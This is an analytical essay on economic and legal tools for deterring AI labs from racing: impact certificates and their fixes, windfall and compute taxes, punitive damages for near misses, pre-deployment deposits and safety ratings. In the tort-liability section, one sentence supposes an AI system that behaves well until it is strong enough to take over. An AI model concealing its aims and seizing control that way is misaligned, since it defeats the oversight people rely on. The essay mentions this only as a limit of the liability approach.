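The benefit to the buyer is less clear, because if a scientist cures malaria and sells the certificate, Harvard will still want to hire the scientist rather than the buyer. The blog post therefore considers letting people sell only the credit for funding a project and keep the credit for doing the work. Blame is even harder to trade, because nobody would choose to buy it.

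That is the central flaw. The owner of a certificate can sell it if the project does good and throw it away if the project does harm, so its price can't fall below zero. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 50% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5.

But the certificate will end up worth either 10 or nothing, so beforehand it is worth 5. Investors would pay up to 5 units to make the project happen, even if they all knew it would probably do more harm than good. They would still pay 5 if the possible harm were 20,000 units.

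*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, another 2022 post, lists shorter AI timelines and more intense competition among labs as possible harms of such projects. For example, if investors had owned certificates for Christiano's work on RLHF, they could have sold them to funders who saw it as a success for safety. They would have owed nothing if every funder had decided that it mainly brought powerful AI forward. The prospect of losing money in an extinction would deter investors even less, since money would then be useless.

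Careful funders can't keep down the price of a harmful project's certificate by refusing to buy it, because the price depends on whoever will pay the most. Betting against the certificate doesn't work either. If the project has a 10% chance of turning out well and earning its investors $1 million, $100,000 is an accurate price, and anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average.

Defenders reply that ordinary companies have the same flaw. Limited liability protects shareholders when a company does more damage than it can pay for, and most countries accept this because they want people to start risky businesses. Critics answer that a harmful business tends to stop growing, and its victims can sue, while a dangerous publication does its damage at once. They add that if a project gets money only because the market exists, every charitable funder has presumably passed it over, sometimes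 for good reason.

### Attempts to repair them

The best-known fix, attributed impact, comes from Denis Drescher and two colleagues, who were building such a market. Funders would credit a project with the good it did or the good people could have expected beforehand, whichever was less. The project in the example had an expected value of −5, so its certificate would be worthless even if the project turned out well.

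The cap also discourages some good projects. A project with a 50% chance of doing 20 units of good and a 50% chance of doing 10 units of harm has an expected value of +5. Funders would pay 5 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so investors could expect only 2.5. If the project cost 3, they would turn it down, although it was worth doing.

Attributed impact also measures a project against an ordinary course of events, rather than against what its seller says would otherwise have happened. This guards against sellers who threaten to do harm unless someone pays them. But it gives people almost no credit for withholding dangerous training methods, since most people don't publish any in an ordinary course of events.

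The main objection is that the cap works only if nearly all funders apply it. Some will prefer a simpler rule, such as buying whatever they like. Others will try to apply it and fail, because people who know that a gamble paid off tend to overestimate how good a bet it was. If the harmful project succeeds and each of 100 independent funders has a 1% chance of misjudging it and paying the full 10 units, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will buy the certificate. This makes the certificate worth about 3.2 units before the project starts, compared with about 0.5 if there are only ten funders. Recording forecasts before a project starts would help against hindsight, but it would not keep out careless funders, since anyone with money can become one.

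A commenter on the 2022 post suggested requiring anyone who wanted to sell a certificate later to deposit money at the start as collateral. A funder could destroy the deposit if the project did harm. In the example, a deposit of more than 10 units makes the project unprofitable, and a deposit of 20 gives investors an expected loss of 5, the same as the world's.

Setting the deposit, though, requires predicting the harm, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. A deposit that is too large also discourages risky but worthwhile projects. One critic expected traders to move to a rival market without deposits, but later agreed that charitable buyers probably wouldn't follow them there.

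Requiring insurance would leave insurers to predict how much harm a project might do. Anyone selling certificates in a project would have to buy a policy that covered all the harm it did, as judged afterwards by a trusted board, and riskier projects would have higher premiums. But people would need to buy the policy before they started, when few would be thinking about selling certificates, and no insurer could pay for an extinction. Market prices also come to reflect risks partly because people who misjudge them go bankrupt. But an insurer can charge far too little to cover a catastrophe that has never happened and still look well run for decades.

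The remaining option is to keep risky projects off the market. Drescher's team said it could delete any certificate and was ready to shut its market down if necessary. As *Impact Markets* observes, this requires organizers who are good at spotting danger. It also works only where somebody is in charge, and a successful market might inspire copies that nobody controls. If the organizers excluded every project that might speed up AI, the market would have no effect on those projects.

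The early trials provide little evidence about any of this. Drescher's team began with a prize round for posts on a web forum, and others ran a few experiments on Optimism, a blockchain. Forum posts rarely have a large chance of doing great harm, and a trial in which the organizers are the only buyers can't show how a reckless funder would affect prices. Drescher's team pointed out that prize contests have much the same flaw, since they pay winners and don't fine anyone, yet people have run them for a long time without causing a catastrophe. That is somewhat reassuring about certificates in general, but few contests have offered large prizes for work that could endanger everyone.

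### Taxes

Unlike a certificate, a tax can make people pay for the harm their activity does to others. Economists call such a tax Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou. Ideally, the rate equals the harm done by one more unit of the activity, such as another ton of carbon dioxide emitted.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) survey the harms that an AI tax might address, including catastrophic risk. But they consider any estimate of the probability or size of a catastrophe inherently speculative, so nobody knows what the tax rate should be.

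One proposal for addressing the dangers of very large models is to tax profits above an ordinary level. Its proponents acknowledge that this windfall tax doesn't distinguish harmful activities from useful ones. A lab that delayed a model's release by two weeks would owe the same tax if its profit were unchanged.

Gan's model suggests that a windfall tax could still do a lot of good, because much of the pressure to hurry comes from the prize for winning. If labs knew that a tax would take the whole prize and leave their ordinary business alone, they would behave as they do in the model when speed doesn't help them win, and the takeoff period would last 55 months instead of 18. If the tax took half the prize, the prize's share of the industry's value would fall from a half to a third, and the pressure that comes from the contest would fall by a third. But the labs would have to believe that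 a government could collect the tax from a company that had just won such a valuable prize. The tax also wouldn't deter people who race for glory or because they distrust their rivals.

A tax on computing power is easier to collect, but it can reward labs for speeding up AI development. If a lab finds a way to train equally good models with half the computing power, its tax per model falls by half, even though it can now build better models sooner. A tax that begins above some amount of training computation also gives labs a reason to stay just below the threshold or split up their work. Faivre and Cen call such thresholds "brittle". A tax on what customers pay for AI services largely misses the training of new models, where most of the acceleration happens.

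Taxing acceleration itself would require the same estimates as assigning blame: how many weeks an action brought powerful AI forward, including through its effect on rivals, and how much each week added to the risk. Some people's estimates of the risk would justify a subsidy instead.

Under some conditions, a government could set a useful rate without knowing the risk. Rearranging the formulas in Gan's model gives the tax on each month of speed that would make racing labs choose the same pace as under a common rule:

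tax = (N − 1)/N × (r + κπ)

As before, N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage from a month's head start, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures, the payment for each month is 2/3 × (0.25% + 3.75%), or about 2.7% of the lab's value. A lab worth $1 trillion would pay about $27 billion for each month, or $6 billion a week.

The formula doesn't include the danger because each lab already weighs the danger to itself. The government could leave that judgement to the labs if they judged well. But the tax makes labs account only for one another's losses. The base case's value for a week's delay, which counts what all Americans stand to lose, is about a hundred times as high as the tax.

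Another problem is that nobody knows exactly how fast a lab was moving until it reaches its goal, and by then it may be too late to collect the tax. A tax authority would have to use earlier signs of speed, such as the time between releases, test scores, or the share of computing power a lab uses to make models more capable. That share is probably the best of these, since a lab controls it directly and an embedded evaluator could check it. However, taxing it would give labs a reason to report computing power used for research as if it were used to serve customers.

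Existing proposals don't base what a company pays on how fast it develops AI. According to Faivre and Cen, Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. A national tax on speed might move some AI development to other countries, since companies can shift computing to places with lower taxes.

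Faivre and Cen make the more practical argument that taxes could pay for oversight. For fiscal year 2026, Congress allotted at most $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. Even a poorly targeted tax could pay for many more people to measure what the labs are doing, and a tax on speed couldn't begin until those people were in place.

### Liability for near misses

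Courts already make companies pay for many of the accidents they cause, but a large enough disaster would put the damages out of reach.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil) proposes charging AI companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, a sum beyond what the victims lost, to cover the risk the company had imposed on everyone else.

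Suppose a lab's conduct creates one microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Among Americans, that is 340 expected deaths, or $3.4 billion in harm at $10 million per death. If the same conduct also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first, a court could order the lab to pay $34 billion after such an accident. The lab's expected payment would then be $3.4 billion, equal to the expected harm.

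The damages quickly become too large to collect. If the smaller accident had only a 0.1% chance of happening, they would have to be $3.4 trillion. For the base case's week of acceleration (190 microdooms), they would be about $6.5 trillion even with a 10% chance of an accident. Weil would also require labs to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous, according to an event notice from Harvard College (2026), and would hold them liable even if they had been careful. Insurance would help cover moderately large damages, but would do little to cover trillions of dollars.

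Weil acknowledges that this approach deters only catastrophes associated with smaller, more likely accidents. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over might never cause such an accident.

Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a lab could block the particular mistakes that lead to lawsuits while its models stayed just as hard to control. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a danger. He wants damages to depend heavily on how much preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but a jury would then have to estimate that effect, and specialists disagree about it.

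*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises other objections. Using punitive damages this way would be new and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that reliably indicate a larger danger may be hard to find. And a company can learn little from a rare, unpredictable verdict about what it should do differently. The paper recommends instead that the government insure AI companies against the disasters that private insurers won't cover, and charge each company a premium based on its risk. The company would learn the price of a dangerous practice before an accident, though the government would have to estimate the risk just as a tax authority would.

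Private insurance might still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that some lesser catastrophes probably have the same causes as an existential one. If an insurer made a lab fix those causes so that the insurer could avoid paying a large claim, both kinds of catastrophe would become less likely.

### Paying before the disaster

In a paper that first appeared in December 2025, Tan shows how liability could deter a lab even though no court could enforce it after an existential catastrophe. The lab would have to hand over the money before deploying its system, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond, whose investors pay out if a specified event occurs. If it then deployed the system without an independent safety certificate, it would lose the money even if nothing went wrong.

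This changes the result of Tan's race. Unlike the shared cost of a disaster, D, the deposit, L, falls only on the player who deploys, so it doesn't cancel out. If q is the probability that the system is safe and I is the cost of deploying it, the player now deploys only when the prize is worth more than

[I + (1 − q)L] / q.

In the earlier example, I was 1, q was one half and D was 10. A player without a deposit would deploy for any prize above 2. A deposit of 10 raises this threshold to 12, where the player's expected gain covers its own expected loss. A deposit of 20 raises it to 22, where the prize also covers the other player's expected loss. Tan therefore recommends a deposit of twice the harm to each player, and calls this the double liability rule.

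The formula doesn't quite match the rule it is supposed to describe. It multiplies the deposit by 1 − q, as if the lab lost the money only when its system was unsafe. But a lab that deployed without a certificate would lose the money for certain, so in the example a deposit of 10 would be enough to raise the threshold to 22. The formula fits better if every lab applies for a certificate and the certifier refuses exactly the unsafe systems, which no certifier could do at present.

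Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. But any deposit raises the threshold somewhat, and a lab might be able to deposit the full amount for a large accident that people would survive. Tan adds that a lab can't tell at deployment whether a failure would be survivable, so precautions against one kind of disaster also protect against the other. That seems plausible for some failures, though the deposit would deter a lab even without this argument, because the lab pays before any disaster happens.

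A lab might also decide that world dominance was worth the deposit. Tan would therefore combine the deposit with a windfall clause, an agreement that the winner shares its gains. If the loser receives a share S, the threshold without a deposit becomes I / [(1 − 2S)q]. In the example, the winner would have to give up about 45% of the prize to raise the threshold to 22. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the winner would have to give up 49.5%. Equal shares would remove any reason to deploy first. The winner would give up a lot, but sharing, unlike the deposit, doesn't require anyone to hold a sum larger than the world economy.

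### Harm through a rival's pace

None of these forms of liability makes a lab pay for speeding up its rivals. If Google's release of Gemini 3 had led OpenAI to hurry GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 had then caused a serious accident, a court could have held OpenAI liable, but not Google, which would only have sold a better product. In a blog post for LawAI, a legal research organization, Weil writes that a lab that takes the lead could make other labs move faster and take less care, but that holding that lab liable for the resulting harm would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

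This can matter even if OpenAI has to pay for all the risk it creates, because a lab that pays for all its risk can still want to win. In Gan's model, labs that count the harm they do to one another still go much faster than they would under a common rule, because they are competing for the prize. Courts are also unlikely to charge a lab for all of its risk. One can argue, however, that full payment would make OpenAI hurry only when the benefits were worth more than the risk, whatever Google did. Charging Google as well would then count the same harm twice.

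Tan's deposit comes closer because it gives every lab a reason to wait, and a lab has less need to hurry if its rivals are waiting. But the deposit applies only to deployment. A lab that published a powerful training method, or frightened its rivals into hurrying by releasing a safe, certified product, would keep its deposit.

### Public ratings

Ratings can affect a company without a new law if customers, employees or investors care about them. The best-known rating of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The institute wants to counteract competitive pressure by making safety practices easy to compare. In the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators.

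eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* lists the index's six groups of indicators: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. None of these is a grade for acceleration, although reviewers may consider a company's pace when they grade something else. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

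Anthropic's top ranking shows how little such a ranking has to do with pace. The company may well have the best safety practices and still have sped up the race, as both Zarkesh and Amodei say it has. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", but the institute's index does not grade companies separately on how fast they develop AI.

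Adding a grade for acceleration would be difficult because the grades depend largely on public documents, which contain little information about how fast a company's unreleased models are improving. The reviewers could grade visible things, such as whether a company supports a common speed limit and whether it lets outsiders confirm a pause. A direct measure of speed might backfire, since many customers and investors would take a bad grade for acceleration as a recommendation. Companies already advertise their places in benchmark rankings.

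### Charging for speed or paying for restraint

| Instrument | What it charges for | Who measures | Is abstention rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact certificate | Nothing | Later funders | Only if a funder chooses to pay for it |
| Certificate with collateral or insurance | Harm, up to the sum deposited or insured | Later funders or a board | Only if a funder chooses to pay for it |
| Windfall tax | Unusually high profits | Tax authority | Indirectly, since winning is worth less |
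| Tax on computing power | Chips or electricity used | Tax authority | Yes, if holding back uses less of them |
| Tax on speed | Weeks of acceleration | Nobody can yet | Yes |
| Punitive damages | Accidents that could have been far worse | Courts | Yes, if it prevents such accidents |
| Deposit before deployment | Deploying without a certificate | Independent certifier | Yes, for systems without a certificate |
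| Public rating | Poor safety practices, through reputation | Expert reviewers | Hardly |

Taxes and deposits can reward labs for holding back without requiring anyone to prove that they did. If a lab pays a charge on every chip it uses to train stronger models, it saves money by using fewer, whatever its reasons. It also gains nothing by threatening to use more, as it might if a funder were paying it to hold back, and this is a large advantage over paying for restraint. A tax on the number of weeks by which a lab speeds up AI development would lose part of that advantage. The lab and the tax authority would argue over how fast development would have gone without the lab's work, and the lab would want to show that its rivals had been about to do the same thing.

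Governments find charges harder to introduce than rewards because the companies that would have to pay can afford to fight them. Faivre and Cen expect AI companies to lobby for exemptions and narrow definitions, while the people a tax would protect are too scattered to organize. But a large company might welcome a charge that smaller rivals couldn't afford.

People who judge labs by their conduct have a deeper objection. Faivre and Cen warn that a company may treat a tax as a license to carry on, and they doubt that governments should put any price on violations of rights such as privacy. The same doubt applies to a risk of extinction. A lab that paid the government $6 billion for arriving a week early would still not have asked the people whose lives it was risking.
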